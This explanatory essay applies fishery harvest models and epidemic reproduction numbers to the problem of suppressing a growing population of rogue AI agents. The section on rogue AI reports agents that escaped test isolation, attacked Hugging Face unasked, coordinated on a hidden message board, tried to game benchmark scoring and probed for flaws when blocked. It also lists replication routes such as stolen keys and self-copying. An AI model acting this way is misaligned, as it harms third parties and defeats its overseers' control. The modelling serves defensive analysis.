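# When a constant removal effort stops holding a growing population down: harvest models, epidemic models and rogue AI

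## What fixed-effort suppression is, and why faster growth threatens it

Fixed-effort suppression means holding a population down by spending the same resources each year on removing its members. Park services use it on invasive fish, and cities use it on rats. Computer security teams might one day have to use it on AI programs that spread from machine to machine. The method can fail even if nobody cuts the budget, as a small invented example shows.

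Suppose a lake has 1,000 unwanted fish. Without fishing, their number would grow by 20% a year. Three crews with nets take out 30% of them each year, so the population shrinks by 10% a year, and after ten years about 350 fish remain. Then the water warms, the fish breed faster, and growth rises to 40%. The crews work as hard as before and still take 30%, but the population now grows by 10% a year and passes 1,000 again in the twelfth year after the warming.

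The fish began to increase when growth passed 30%, but nobody at the lake would have noticed much, because the fish still decline by 1% a year at 29% growth and increase by only 1% a year at 31%. Crews who judge their work by the size of the catch could even think they are succeeding, since the catch falls to about 105 fish a year and then climbs back towards 300.

### The terms

Ecologists call the 20% (later 40%) the intrinsic growth rate, r. This is the rate per head at which a small, uncrowded population grows when nobody removes its members, after subtracting natural deaths. Carrying capacity, K, is the size at which an unharvested population stops growing because food, space or some other resource runs out.

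Suppose the lake can feed 100,000 fish. A thousand fish are hardly crowded, so the case above could ignore crowding, but this also means the comeback continues past 1,000. In the simplest models, growth per head falls in a straight line as the lake fills, from r when it is nearly empty to zero at K, here 100,000 fish. Growth that starts at 40% falls to 30%, the rate at which the crews remove fish, when the lake is a quarter full, so the population levels off at 25,000.

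Effort, E, is the resources the remover uses, such as the three crews here, or boat-days, contact tracers, or security analysts and their computers in other cases. Catchability, q, is the share of the population that one unit of effort removes per unit of time, which here is 10% a year for each crew. The removal rate, m, is E times q, or 30% a year. Removal equals growth when effort is r/q, which is two crews before the warming and four after it.

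The same effort can produce different removal rates. If the fish learn to avoid the nets, q falls, and the removal rate falls with it even though the town pays the same wages. A fixed effort can therefore fail because the population grows faster or because its members become harder to catch. The lake case holds q constant so that only growth changes.

Under a fixed effort, the crews take the same share of the fish each year, so the catch rises and falls with the population. Under a fixed quota, they take the same number however many fish there are. That number is a larger share of a smaller population, so a quota speeds up both decline and growth compared with a fixed effort. Say the town sets a quota of 100 a year when 350 fish are left. With growth at 20%, the lake gains 70 fish in the first year and loses 100, and the last fish is gone in the seventh year. With growth at 40%, it gains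 140 in the first year and loses 100. The quota then removes a smaller share every year, and the population passes 1,000 in the sixth year, rather than in the twelfth as it would under a fixed effort.

### Two meanings of "holding down"

The town could ask its crews to eliminate the fish or to keep their numbers tolerably low. Elimination is harder while it lasts, because removal has to outpace growth until the last fish is gone, including when the population is small and uncrowded. In the simplest model, that is when it grows fastest per head. Once the fish are gone, the crews can stop, though someone still has to watch for new arrivals.

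Suppression, in the strict sense of holding a population at a low level without eliminating it, takes less effort in any one year than elimination. If the town can tolerate 25,000 fish, crowding slows the population's growth enough that three crews can hold it there even when r is 40%. But the crews have to keep working indefinitely, so they will face every later rise in the growth rate. If r rose to 60%, the same three crews would hold the lake at 50,000 fish, twice as many as the town had decided to tolerate.

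Much of the mathematics for this comes from fisheries science, where the aim is to make the stock last. Beyond a certain fishing effort, boats take fish faster than even an uncrowded stock can replace them, and the stock collapses. A fishery manager tries to stay well below that threshold, while someone suppressing a pest tries to keep the removal effort above it.

The same models apply to fisheries and pest control, but the advice drawn from them is reversed. Faster breeding lets a fishery support more boats, but it makes a pest harder to control. A fishery manager who is unsure of the growth rate r should assume a low value, because overfishing is the worse mistake, while a pest controller should assume a high value to avoid removing too few pests.

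### What a rogue AI population would be

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line, without a person approving each step. A rogue AI population would be a set of such agents that run outside anyone's authorised control and can add more agents to the set.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe several ways agents could increase their numbers. They could steal API keys, the credentials a program uses to call a company's model, and run more agents on the owner's account. They could break into computers and install an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. They could also copy their own model's files to outside servers, or recruit AI systems that are already running. Cryptojacking, in which hackers use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, is the precedent for running on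 stolen computing power.

Such a population would also lose members as agents used up their computing budgets, lost access to machines, or met defenders who shut them down. A single successful copy is therefore weak evidence of growth, because, as Crawley and Tanaka point out, a population grows only while additions outpace losses. The lake example works the same way. Agents that cooperate may also break into systems more easily as their number rises, so a large group could grow where a small one would die out.

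The lake warmed by chance, but for AI agents the growth rate r normally rises unless defences keep improving too. Crawley and Tanaka make r depend on skill at breaking into computers, and developers keep releasing models with more of that skill, so defences have to improve as quickly to stop r rising. For a fixed effort, this difference from fish matters more.

Investigators have found agents that broke into systems without permission, but as of December 2026 nobody is known to have found a self-sustaining population of this kind. The best-documented break-in is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. It began inside OpenAI, during tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems exploit software flaws. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that the agents found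 an unknown flaw in the infrastructure meant to isolate them, reached the wider internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards to see the full extent of the agents' hacking ability.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation group METR and a Redwood Research contractor, describes a several-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to the METR figures that Franzen reports, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They divided up the work and tried to get around the benchmark's scoring. Some risked their own scores on experiments whose results might help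 the others.

This was a growing population in one sense, and Crawley and Tanaka cite the incident as an example of recruitment. But the recruits were agents taking part in OpenAI's own tests. To outlast those tests, the population would have had to keep adding members on machines that OpenAI could not switch off, and the accounts of the attack describe nothing like that.

Other cases have the same limits. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers also linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a repository of Ruby software, in May. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems.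 One agent, asked to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s, ran into an obstacle and began testing for security flaws. Jack Cable of the security company Corridor, who helped investigate some of these cases, called the hacks "quite rudimentary".

### The dispute over an AI botnet

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

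His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that a swarm that behaved no worse but was more capable could have done catastrophic damage. As in the lake case, defences that were good enough stop being so when ability rises, even if behaviour stays the same.

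Many security experts did not believe it. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it "not a credible warning". He complained that Amodei had not explained how the exploitation would work, how the botnet would persist, or how it would escape law enforcement (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that the internet is a patchwork of different networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover hard to picture (Sabin, 2026, *The agents that could take over the internet — or not*).

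Others objected that the Hugging Face attack was weak evidence. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the test environment's security was extremely lax and that the agents did what their training had rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called it negligence. Both appear in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026). They have a point that one test with the safeguards turned down can prove only so much. Whether the agents had their own agenda matters less here, because a population's growth depends on its additions and losses, whatever its members' motives.

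The strongest objection concerns hardware. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said there was "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves out and running in the wild, because they need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made the same argument to Ortutay and added that he would find the fear more realistic if there were evidence that such a model could replicate itself on other systems. In the terms used here, they are arguing that the best models have a tiny carrying capacity, K, and a growth rate, r, close to zero.

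That is a strong argument against one route, copying a top model's files onto hijacked machines. It is weaker against smaller open-weight models and against stolen API keys, since agents using stolen keys run in the provider's own data centre. In Ortutay's report, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described another way around it: an agent could rent computing from a cloud provider, or run there without the paying customer noticing.

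Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, gave Sabin an answer that covers most of these routes. Ordinary botnets run on hijacked devices and cost almost nothing to operate, he said, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing. A company that sells access to its model can watch for the swarm and cut it off, and with open models somebody has to pay for the hardware. He called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". How well it works depends on how quickly providers notice the swarm, though, and it fails if agents can steal computing faster than its owners take it back.

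Amodei had some support. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software and build defences.

Later statements have not settled the matter. In October, Cable told Sabin that the agents were mostly exploiting kinds of flaws that defenders had known about for decades and knew how to prevent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) still held that AI development was speeding up and needed to be slowed down. The period he named in September runs from March to September 2027, so his forecast is still open.

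The doubters have the stronger case about the phrase "the entire internet", because Amodei did not say how a swarm would spread that far. But a population could become a removal problem long before then. The doubters' best arguments are that hardware is expensive and that providers can shut the swarm down. These arguments describe the growth rate and the removal rate as they stood in the autumn of 2026, and either could change.

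In the lake, if the fish's growth rate starts at 20% and rises by two percentage points a year, three crews can hold the population steady for five years. After that, the town needs another crew every five years. Nobody has measured the growth rate of AI agents or how quickly it rises. We can therefore only ask in general terms how long a given effort can hold down a population whose growth rate keeps rising, and how fast the effort must grow to keep up.

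## Finding the critical effort in a harvest model

Answering both questions requires an equation with terms for growth, crowding and removal. Fisheries scientists have used one, the Gordon-Schaefer model, since the 1950s. It is named after the economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer.

Gordon came to the subject through a survey of Prince Edward Island in Canada, where the number of lobster fishermen and traps kept rising while the catch did not. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced such waste to the lack of ownership of fish in the sea. Schaefer (1954), in *Some aspects of the dynamics of populations*, set out a law of growth for fish stocks and applied it to Pacific halibut and California sardines. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, read both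 men's letters and concluded that Schaefer added Gordon's costs and revenues to his own biological model in 1957. Many accounts credit Gordon with combining the two, but his equations did not include time.

A pest controller can leave out the economic half of a harvest model, because a removal crew on a fixed wage keeps going when costs rise. Fishermen live off the catch, so rising costs may stop them before the fish die out, as Pollock points out in *Fisheries*.

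### From growth and removal to r/q

Let N be the size of the population. Without crowding or removal, it would gain rN members a year. Crowding multiplies this gain by (1 − N/K), which is the straight-line decline of the lake example, and removal takes away qEN a year. Together these terms make the equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − qEN

The rates here act continuously, whereas the lake example used yearly steps. A removal rate, m = qE, of 0.4 a year would take about 33% of a population that did not grow, rather than 40%, because the population shrinks during the year as crews remove it. The rate can therefore exceed 1.

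The population stops changing when the right-hand side is zero. That happens when N = 0, or when growth per head equals the removal rate, r(1 − N/K) = qE. Solving for N gives the equilibrium:

N* = K(1 − qE/r)

If the population is below N*, less crowding raises growth per head above removal, and numbers rise. If it is above N*, removal exceeds growth and numbers fall. Any population, however small, therefore ends up at N* as long as effort is below r/q. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management* describes this as an advantage, because a fish stock under constant effort recovers after a bad year. For a pest controller it is a drawback, because the pests also recover after a hard winter.

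As effort rises, N* falls, reaching zero at the critical effort, E = r/q. Above this effort, the formula gives a negative number of fish, which has no physical meaning, and the population declines to zero from any starting size. The course notes *Constant effort harvesting model* describe this change as an exchange of stability. Zero is unstable below the critical effort, because a few fish could repopulate the lake, and becomes stable above it.

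Effort exactly at the critical level is of little practical use because the population falls too slowly. The equation reduces to dN/dt = −rN²/K, so the decline slows as the population shrinks. With r at 0.5 a year, a population at 1% of K would take 200 years to halve. Even an effort 20% above critical, with m at 0.6, would take about 69 years to reduce 1,000 fish to one. Twice the critical effort would take about 14 years.

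QuantEcon's example has r = 0.5, K = 1,000 tonnes and q = 0.01, so the critical effort is 50 units. Half that effort halves the stock to 500 tonnes and yields 125 tonnes a year, the largest sustainable catch. Efforts of 10 and 40 units both yield 80 tonnes a year, but from stocks of 800 and 200 tonnes, so a controller who knew only the catch could not tell whether a pest was thriving or well suppressed.

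### Why K does not move the threshold

Doubling the carrying capacity K doubles the suppressed population N* but doesn't change the critical effort r/q, which doesn't depend on K. When only a few fish are left, they are uncrowded in a small lake as well as in a large one, so eliminating them takes the same effort in both.

Silliman (1968), in *Interaction of Food Level and Exploitation in Experimental Fish Populations*, offers some indirect evidence that the critical effort does not depend on K. He kept guppies in nine tanks and fed them 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times a standard diet. Before any removal, the populations on these diets averaged 14.5, 26.0 and 36.6 grams. He then removed 25%, 33% or 50% of the catchable fish every three weeks, with one tank for each combination of diet and removal rate. The largest catch came at a removal rate near 33% on every diet. In the model, the effort that gives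 the largest catch is half the critical effort, so it should not depend on K either. However, Silliman did not drive any population to extinction or repeat any combination in a second tank.

This matters for the hardware argument in the botnet dispute, because a low K does not by itself make a swarm easier to eliminate. A shortage of machines lowers the critical effort only if it also slows the spread of a small swarm, which it might well do.

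### What happens when r rises

Idels and Wang, in *Harvesting Fisheries Management Strategies With Modified Effort Function*, work through a case with r = 0.5 and a removal rate of 0.4 a year, which holds the population at 0.2K. Suppose r then rises by 10% each year, to 0.55, 0.605 and so on, while the effort stays the same. The table gives the equilibrium for that effort and for one 50% larger. All the numbers are illustrative.

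| Years | r per year | N* with m = 0.4 | N* with m = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20K | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.27K | 0 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.34K | 0.01K |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.40K | 0.10K |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.45K | 0.18K |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.50K | 0.25K |

With m at 0.4, the effort is always below critical, and the suppressed level rises gradually from 0.2K to 0.5K over five years. To keep it at 0.2K, the crews would have to raise their effort by 10% a year as well.

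With m at 0.6, the removal effort is 20% above the critical effort, so the population starts to decline toward zero. If the critical effort rises 10% a year, it reaches 0.6 after ln(1.2)/ln(1.1), or about 1.9 years. By then a small population has shrunk by only about 9%, and it is back at its original size about 3.7 years after the start. The crews would have seen only a small decline and a recovery by that point, with much larger growth still to come.

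The population also takes time to reach N*, so a headcount understates how much control a fixed effort has lost. If r rises smoothly and m is 0.4, a population that starts at 0.2K reaches about 0.31K after five years, when N* is already 0.50K. Even if r then stopped rising, the population would still grow by about another 60%.

### Tight suppression is the most sensitive

The same formula gives the effect of a small rise in r on the suppressed population. With m in place of qE, the equilibrium is N* = K(1 − m/r), and its slope with respect to r is Km/r². Multiplying the slope by r/N* turns it into a ratio of percentages:

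% change in N* for a 1% change in r = (m/r)/(1 − m/r)

The denominator is the equilibrium population as a fraction of K, so the ratio grows as suppression gets tighter. The formula holds for very small changes, while the table below uses the exact equilibria.

| m/r | N* | Increase in N* if r rises 1% | Increase in N* if r rises 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50K | 1% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 0.20K | 4% | 36% |
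| 0.95 | 0.05K | 19% | 173% |
| 0.99 | 0.01K | 98% | 900% |

If a team has reduced a population to 1% of K, a 10% rise in r will thus make it grow tenfold, because N* depends on the difference between the growth and removal rates, which were almost equal before the rise.

These are relative increases. In absolute terms, the same 10% rise adds about 0.05K to the loosely held population in the top row and 0.09K to the tightly held one in the bottom row, less than a twofold difference. If harm is proportional to population size, tight suppression is still much better. But if the plan relies on the population staying below some small limit, a minor change in r can make it fail.

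Catchability, q, matters as much as the growth rate, r, because the critical effort depends only on their ratio. If a pest becomes 1% harder to catch, the critical effort rises by about as much as if the pest bred 1% faster.

### The guppy experiment

Silliman and Gutsell (1958), in *Experimental Exploitation of Fish Populations*, tested fixed removal rates on guppies. They raised four populations in aquariums of about 17 litres, with the same food, light and space. They chose two at random for harvesting and left the other two unharvested. A fence of glass rods in one corner of each tank gave newborn fish a refuge, since adult guppies eat their young.

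Harvesting began in week 40. Every three weeks, roughly the interval between guppy broods, the researchers netted the fish one at a time and removed a fixed share of all but the smallest fry. They started at 25%, taking every fourth fish, then changed the rate to 10% in week 79, 50% in week 121 and 75% in week 151.

The table gives the average weight of the two harvested populations at the last two removals before each change of rate. For the controls, it gives the average over the later part of the experiment.

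| Share removed every three weeks | Weight before removal | Share of unharvested weight |
|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 32 g | 100% |
| 10% | 22 g | 70% |
| 25% | 15 g | 46% |
| 50% | 6.5 g | 20% |
| 75% | No equilibrium | Fell towards zero |

At 75%, one population died out in week 170 and the other was down to a single fish in week 174. The control populations fluctuated but showed no long decline, so the harvesting was almost certainly the cause. The experiment supports the model's central claim that a constant effort can hold a population at a lower level up to some threshold and eliminates it beyond that.

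Silliman and Gutsell located the threshold only roughly, extending a curve by eye to about 59% removal every three weeks. They also doubted whether the populations had stabilized at 50% removal. One population fell from 11.9 grams in week 127 to 7.0 grams in week 148, and if that decline had continued, 50% removal would have been enough to drive it extinct.

The model fits the shape of the response less well, because light removal reduced the guppies more than the model predicts. In the model, N* falls in a straight line as the removal rate rises. If that line ran from 32 grams with no removal to zero at 59% removal, with the percentages converted to continuous rates, the populations would have weighed about 28 grams under 10% removal and 22 grams under 25%. They weighed 22 and 15 grams. The largest catch also came when the stock was at about a third of its unharvested weight, while the model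 predicts it at half.

Silliman and Gutsell varied the removal rate but did not deliberately vary the growth rate, r. Their result is therefore good evidence for a threshold, but not for how a suppressed population responds when r rises.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. QuantEcon describes the case of lingcod off the US Pacific coast, where boats fished above the level that gives the largest sustainable catch for nearly three decades. By 1993 the stock had fallen to about 27% of the size that would support that catch. Managers cut fishing sharply from 1999, and by 2004 the stock had passed that size. The model predicts such a recovery when m falls relative to r, although an unusually good year for young fish in 1999 also helped.

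In *Fishing for aphids*, Charnov, Frazer and colleagues (1977) removed pea aphids from lucerne in British Columbia at various rates, and the populations never reached a steady state. The relation between effort and catch differed between rising and falling populations. The formula for N* may therefore be unreliable for a pest whose growth rate keeps changing, because such a population never reaches a steady state either.

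### Where the model fails

The equation assumes that all the fish are alike, equally exposed to removal, and born in the lake. It also assumes that crews can remove any number of fish they meet, which stops being true once they reach full capacity.

Age is the first thing the equation leaves out. One of the harvested guppy populations had 134 fish when removal began. It fell to 61 fish by week 52, then rose to 150 by week 61. But 131 of those 150 were juveniles, and the population's total weight had fallen by more than half, from about 30 grams to less than 14. Removing adults had freed food and space, so more of the young survived. Someone who only counted the fish would have concluded that harvesting had failed.

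Crowding can also distort a count. *Vital-Rate Feedback and Threshold Harvesting in Size-Structured Populations* (2026) models a fish population by length. In the model, heavier competition increases the density of the smallest fish and reduces that of larger ones. The small fish grow more slowly, so they stay small for longer. A single N cannot show this, and r and q may also differ between young and old.

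Refuges matter more for elimination. If 20% of the population is always out of reach, the crews need 25% more effort to reach the threshold. A refuge that always shelters a fixed number is worse, because no amount of effort brings the population below that number. There is then no critical effort for elimination until somebody finds the refuge. Idels and Wang study a policy that takes fish only from the part of the stock above a set size, and the same arithmetic applies to this kind of refuge. With r = 0.5, m = 0.4 and a refuge for 0.2K, the population settles at about 0.51K, compared with 0.2K without the refuge.

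Immigration also removes the sharp threshold. Suppose ten fish a year swim in from a neighbouring lake, r is 0.5 and m is 0.6. The population then settles near 100, which is the number of arrivals divided by the gap between removal and growth. If r rises to 0.55, the population doubles to 200, and at 0.59 it is near 1,000, although removal still exceeds growth. Cutting off the arrivals would eliminate the fish in all three cases, so it may be a better use of money than another crew.

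The model omits the strong Allee effect, in which a population below a certain size shrinks even without removal. Pollock thinks it reasonable to suppose that every fish population has such a threshold. The effect can arise when animals have trouble finding mates, and AI agents that break into systems more easily in large groups might have something like it. For such a population, r/q can overstate the effort needed to eliminate it.

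### The hydra effect

In the Gordon-Schaefer model, more removal always means a smaller population. Some real populations might instead get larger as removal increases. Ecologists call this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

It requires overcompensation, which means crowding so severe that a large breeding stock leaves fewer young than a medium-sized one. Thinning the breeders then increases the next generation. Liz and Hilker (2014), in *Harvesting and Dynamics in Some One-Dimensional Population Models*, demonstrate this with a standard model of animals that breed once and die. In their main example, a small population multiplies about twentyfold each generation. If crews remove a share of the adults before breeding, the average number of animals after breeding rises with that share up to 86%, where it is about two and a half times the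 average without removal. Above 86% it falls steeply, and at 95% the population dies out.

The threshold for elimination therefore still exists, but the effects of removal below it are misleading. A controller who increased removal step by step from zero would see the problem get worse nearly all the way to the threshold, and might give up just before removal began to work.

Whether anyone sees the effect depends on when they count the population. At 86% removal, the number of adults just before each removal is two and a half times what it would be without harvesting, but the number left afterwards is only a third of what it would be. Two teams counting at different times could therefore report opposite effects, and both would be right. The number left after removal falls even when the share removed is small. Harvesting earlier in the season strengthens the effect but does not change the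 critical share in this model.

Liz and Hilker also find that removal can destabilize a steady population. In a version of their model where just over half the adults survive to breed again, removing 30% sets off lasting oscillations, removing 70% calms them, and removing 96% drives the population extinct. A jump in numbers after a change in effort is therefore weak evidence that r has risen. Before concluding that it has, the controller would have to compare counts from the same point in the breeding cycle over several generations.

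## Finding the same threshold with the control reproduction number

The guppy experiments did not show how a suppressed population responds when its growth rate rises. The COVID-19 pandemic came close to testing this. New variants made the virus more transmissible several times between 2020 and 2022, while governments already had control measures in place, and epidemiologists measured the result. They usually work with reproduction numbers rather than with r and q, so we first need to express the threshold in terms of reproduction numbers.

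### From R0 to Rc

Suppose one infected person infects b others a day while nearly everyone else is susceptible, meaning able to catch the infection. Infected people recover at a rate of c a day, so an infection lasts 1/c days on average. Multiplying the two gives the basic reproduction number, the average number of new cases one case causes in a fully susceptible population without control measures:

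R0 = b/c

Now suppose health workers also find and isolate infected people at a rate of m a day. The average time a case spends infecting others falls to 1/(c + m) days, which gives the control reproduction number:

Rc = b/(c + m)

An outbreak grows when Rc is above 1, which means that b is greater than c + m, or that m is less than b − c. Without controls, a small outbreak grows at a rate of b − c per head, which is the intrinsic growth rate, r. The conditions Rc = 1 and m = r are therefore the same threshold. Unlike a caught fish, an isolated patient is still in the population, but no longer infects others.

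### The SIS model is a harvest model

The two approaches also agree about large outbreaks if people can catch the infection again as soon as they recover. Epidemiologists call this the SIS model, for susceptible, infected, susceptible, and use it for trachoma and some sexually transmitted infections. Let I be the infected share of the population. Only the remaining share, 1 − I, can catch the infection, so the equation is:

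dI/dt = b(1 − I)I − cI − mI

Collecting the terms gives:

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/K) − mI, with r = b − c and K = (b − c)/b

This is the Gordon-Schaefer equation with m in place of qE. *Stochastic contagion models without immunity* notes that the SIS model without added removal is equivalent to the logistic equation of ecology, and *Hamiltonian Analysis of Subcritical Stochastic Epidemic Dynamics* draws the same equivalence for the version that includes chance. Susceptible people play the role that food plays in the ecological model. As the infection spreads, more of an infected person's contacts already have it, so growth per infected person falls linearly as the number of infected people rises.

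*A survey on Lyapunov functions for epidemic compartmental models* shows that the infection settles at K without removal. Removal lowers this level to K(1 − m/r), which simplifies to 1 − 1/Rc.

In the lake, r could rise while K stayed the same, but in the SIS model raising b increases both. A more transmissible variant therefore spreads faster and levels off at a higher level of infection, although the threshold still depends only on r.

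### A variant that is 50% more transmissible

In an invented example, an infection lasts ten days on average, so c is 0.1 a day, and b is 0.25. Then a variant appears that spreads 50% more easily.

| | Original strain | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate, b, per day | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| R0 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Growth rate without controls, r, per day | 0.15 | 0.275 |
| Level without controls, K | 60% | 73% |
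| Removal rate needed, per day | above 0.15 | above 0.275 |
| Rc with m fixed at 0.16 | 0.96 | 1.44 |
| Final level with m fixed at 0.16 | 0 | 31% |

When m is 0.16, cases of the original strain halve about every 69 days. Cases of the variant double every six days at first, and the infection settles at about 31% of the population, even though health workers isolate people as quickly as before.

The required removal rate rose by 83% when transmission rose by 50%, because recovery offsets the same 0.1 a day of transmission for both strains and removal has to cover the whole increase. In general, a 50% rise in b raises the required removal rate by 50% times R0/(R0 − 1), where R0 is the value before the rise. That is about 63% for an infection with an R0 of 5, but 250% for one with an R0 of 1.25. An infection that is easy to control can therefore need several times the removal effort after a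 modest rise in transmission, though from a low base.

The health workers would have to isolate people after less than 3.6 days on average, instead of 6.7, leaving aside those who recover first.

Masks and closed venues block a share of transmission instead of removing infected people. If they block a share p, the reproduction number becomes R0(1 − p), so the outbreak shrinks when p is greater than 1 − 1/R0. That threshold is 60% for the original strain and 73% for the variant. The increase looks smaller than 83%, but the share of transmission a city can let through falls from 40% to 27%. A city that had already closed whatever was easiest to close would have to cut the remaining transmission by a third.

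### Dividing R or subtracting from r

In *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, Dushoff and Park (2021) call R the strength of an epidemic and r its speed, and they measure interventions on the same two scales. A constant-strength intervention, such as idealised vaccination or social distancing, reduces transmission by the same factor, θ, throughout each infection, so it divides R by θ. A constant-speed intervention, such as idealised contact tracing, isolates infected people at a constant rate, ϕ, so it subtracts ϕ from r. The removal rate m in a harvest model lowers r in the same way.

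The outbreak shrinks if θ is greater than R, or if ϕ is greater than r. For any outbreak whose details are known, both scales give the same answer, because R = 1 and r = 0 are the same threshold.

Two measures that reduce R equally can still lead to different growth rates for a faster variant. In the example above, isolating people at 0.16 a day divides R by 2.6, and so does blocking about 62% of transmission. The variant's reproduction number is 1.44 with either measure, but its cases double every six days under isolation and every 16 days under blocking. Isolation mostly prevents transmission late in each infection, so the transmission that remains happens earlier and cases grow faster. A planner who knew only that the reproduction number had risen to 1.44 could badly misjudge how much time was left.

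The difference is larger when nobody knows why a variant is growing faster. Early on, analysts can observe its speed but have to infer its strength from the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. The table shows three invented infections that all grow by 0.2 a day without controls.

| Average length of infection | R0 | Isolation rate needed, per day | Share of transmission to block |
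|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2 | above 0.2 | above 50% |
| 10 days | 3 | above 0.2 | above 67% |
| 20 days | 5 | above 0.2 | above 80% |

A country can calculate the isolation rate it needs from the growth in cases alone, but to calculate how much distancing it needs, it also has to know how long the infection lasts.

*The importance of the generation interval in investigating dynamics and control* (Park, Bolker and colleagues, 2022) simulates this problem for a coronavirus variant. Before controls begin on day 30, the older strain holds steady and the variant grows at a rate of 0.1 a day. Park and colleagues set a constant-strength measure and a constant-speed measure to bring the variant's reproduction number down to 0.9, assuming its average generation interval is five days. If the interval is really 7.5 days, the variant's initial reproduction number is about 2.0 by their formula, instead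 of 1.6. The constant-strength measure then lowers it only to about 1.1, so the variant keeps growing. Under the constant-speed measure, the variant declines at the same rate whatever the interval.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a variant of the invented infection transmits 50% faster, but people also recover 50% faster. Its R0 is still 2.5, so blocking 62% of transmission still works. But its growth rate is 0.225 a day, so isolation at 0.16 a day is too slow to stop it.

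Dushoff and Park find the same contrast with HIV. They assume that a condom programme cuts transmission by 75%, which divides R by four. Whether that stops the epidemic growing depends on how much transmission happens soon after infection, because the observed growth implies a lower R when more transmission is early. Their forecast for a testing and treatment programme hardly depends on the share of early transmission, which is uncertain.

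Real measures mix the two kinds. Contact tracing removes people at some speed, but it misses some people altogether, which acts like a limit on its strength. Distancing rules can also prompt sick people to stay at home sooner. Park and colleagues think most COVID-19 controls acted mainly by dividing R, so a forecast that only subtracted a removal rate from r would have been misleading for those controls.

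### Alpha and the English lockdowns

COVID-19 leaves people immune for a time, so the SIS model's final levels do not apply to it, but the threshold still does if R accounts for existing immunity. Epidemiologists write Rt for the reproduction number on a given date, which reflects the immunity and control measures at that time.

The Alpha variant (B.1.1.7) first appeared in southeast England in September 2020. England began its second national lockdown on 5 November because of an earlier surge unrelated to Alpha. Shops, pubs and leisure venues closed, while schools stayed open. According to the review *Biological Properties of SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, *Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Vöhringer, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) put the average Rt during the lockdown at 1.25 for Alpha and 0.85 for other lineages.

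At those rates, cases of the older lineages would fall by almost half in four generations, or about three weeks, while cases of Alpha would more than double. The lockdown was strict enough to control the older lineages, which it was designed for, but not Alpha. The growth of a rare variant can be hard to see while total cases are falling.

Both strains spread under the same national rules, so comparing them removes much of the effect of policy. In *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*, Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021) compared them in several ways, using more than 150,000 viral genomes from across the UK and routine tests, some of which failed to detect one gene when the sample was Alpha. The table gives some of their estimates of how much higher Alpha's reproduction number was.

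| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Alpha's share of genomes, UK regions | 77% | 73–81% |
| Growth of Alpha's share of routine tests, English regions | 83% | 81–84% |
| Local Rt compared with Alpha's share, allowing for unexplained changes over time | 43% | 38–48% |
| The same comparison without that allowance | 57% | 52–62% |
| Transmission model with two strains | 82% | 43–130% |

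Davies and colleagues report an increase of 43 to 90%, with 95% intervals spanning 38 to 130%. Most single methods give narrow intervals, but the estimates differ between methods by much more than the width of those intervals, so the full range is the better guide to the uncertainty.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the generation interval. In the genome data, Alpha grew faster than the previously dominant lineage by 0.104 a day. This makes its reproduction number 77% higher if the generation interval is 5.5 days, as Davies and colleagues assumed, but about 45% higher if it is 3.6 days, the shorter interval they also tried.

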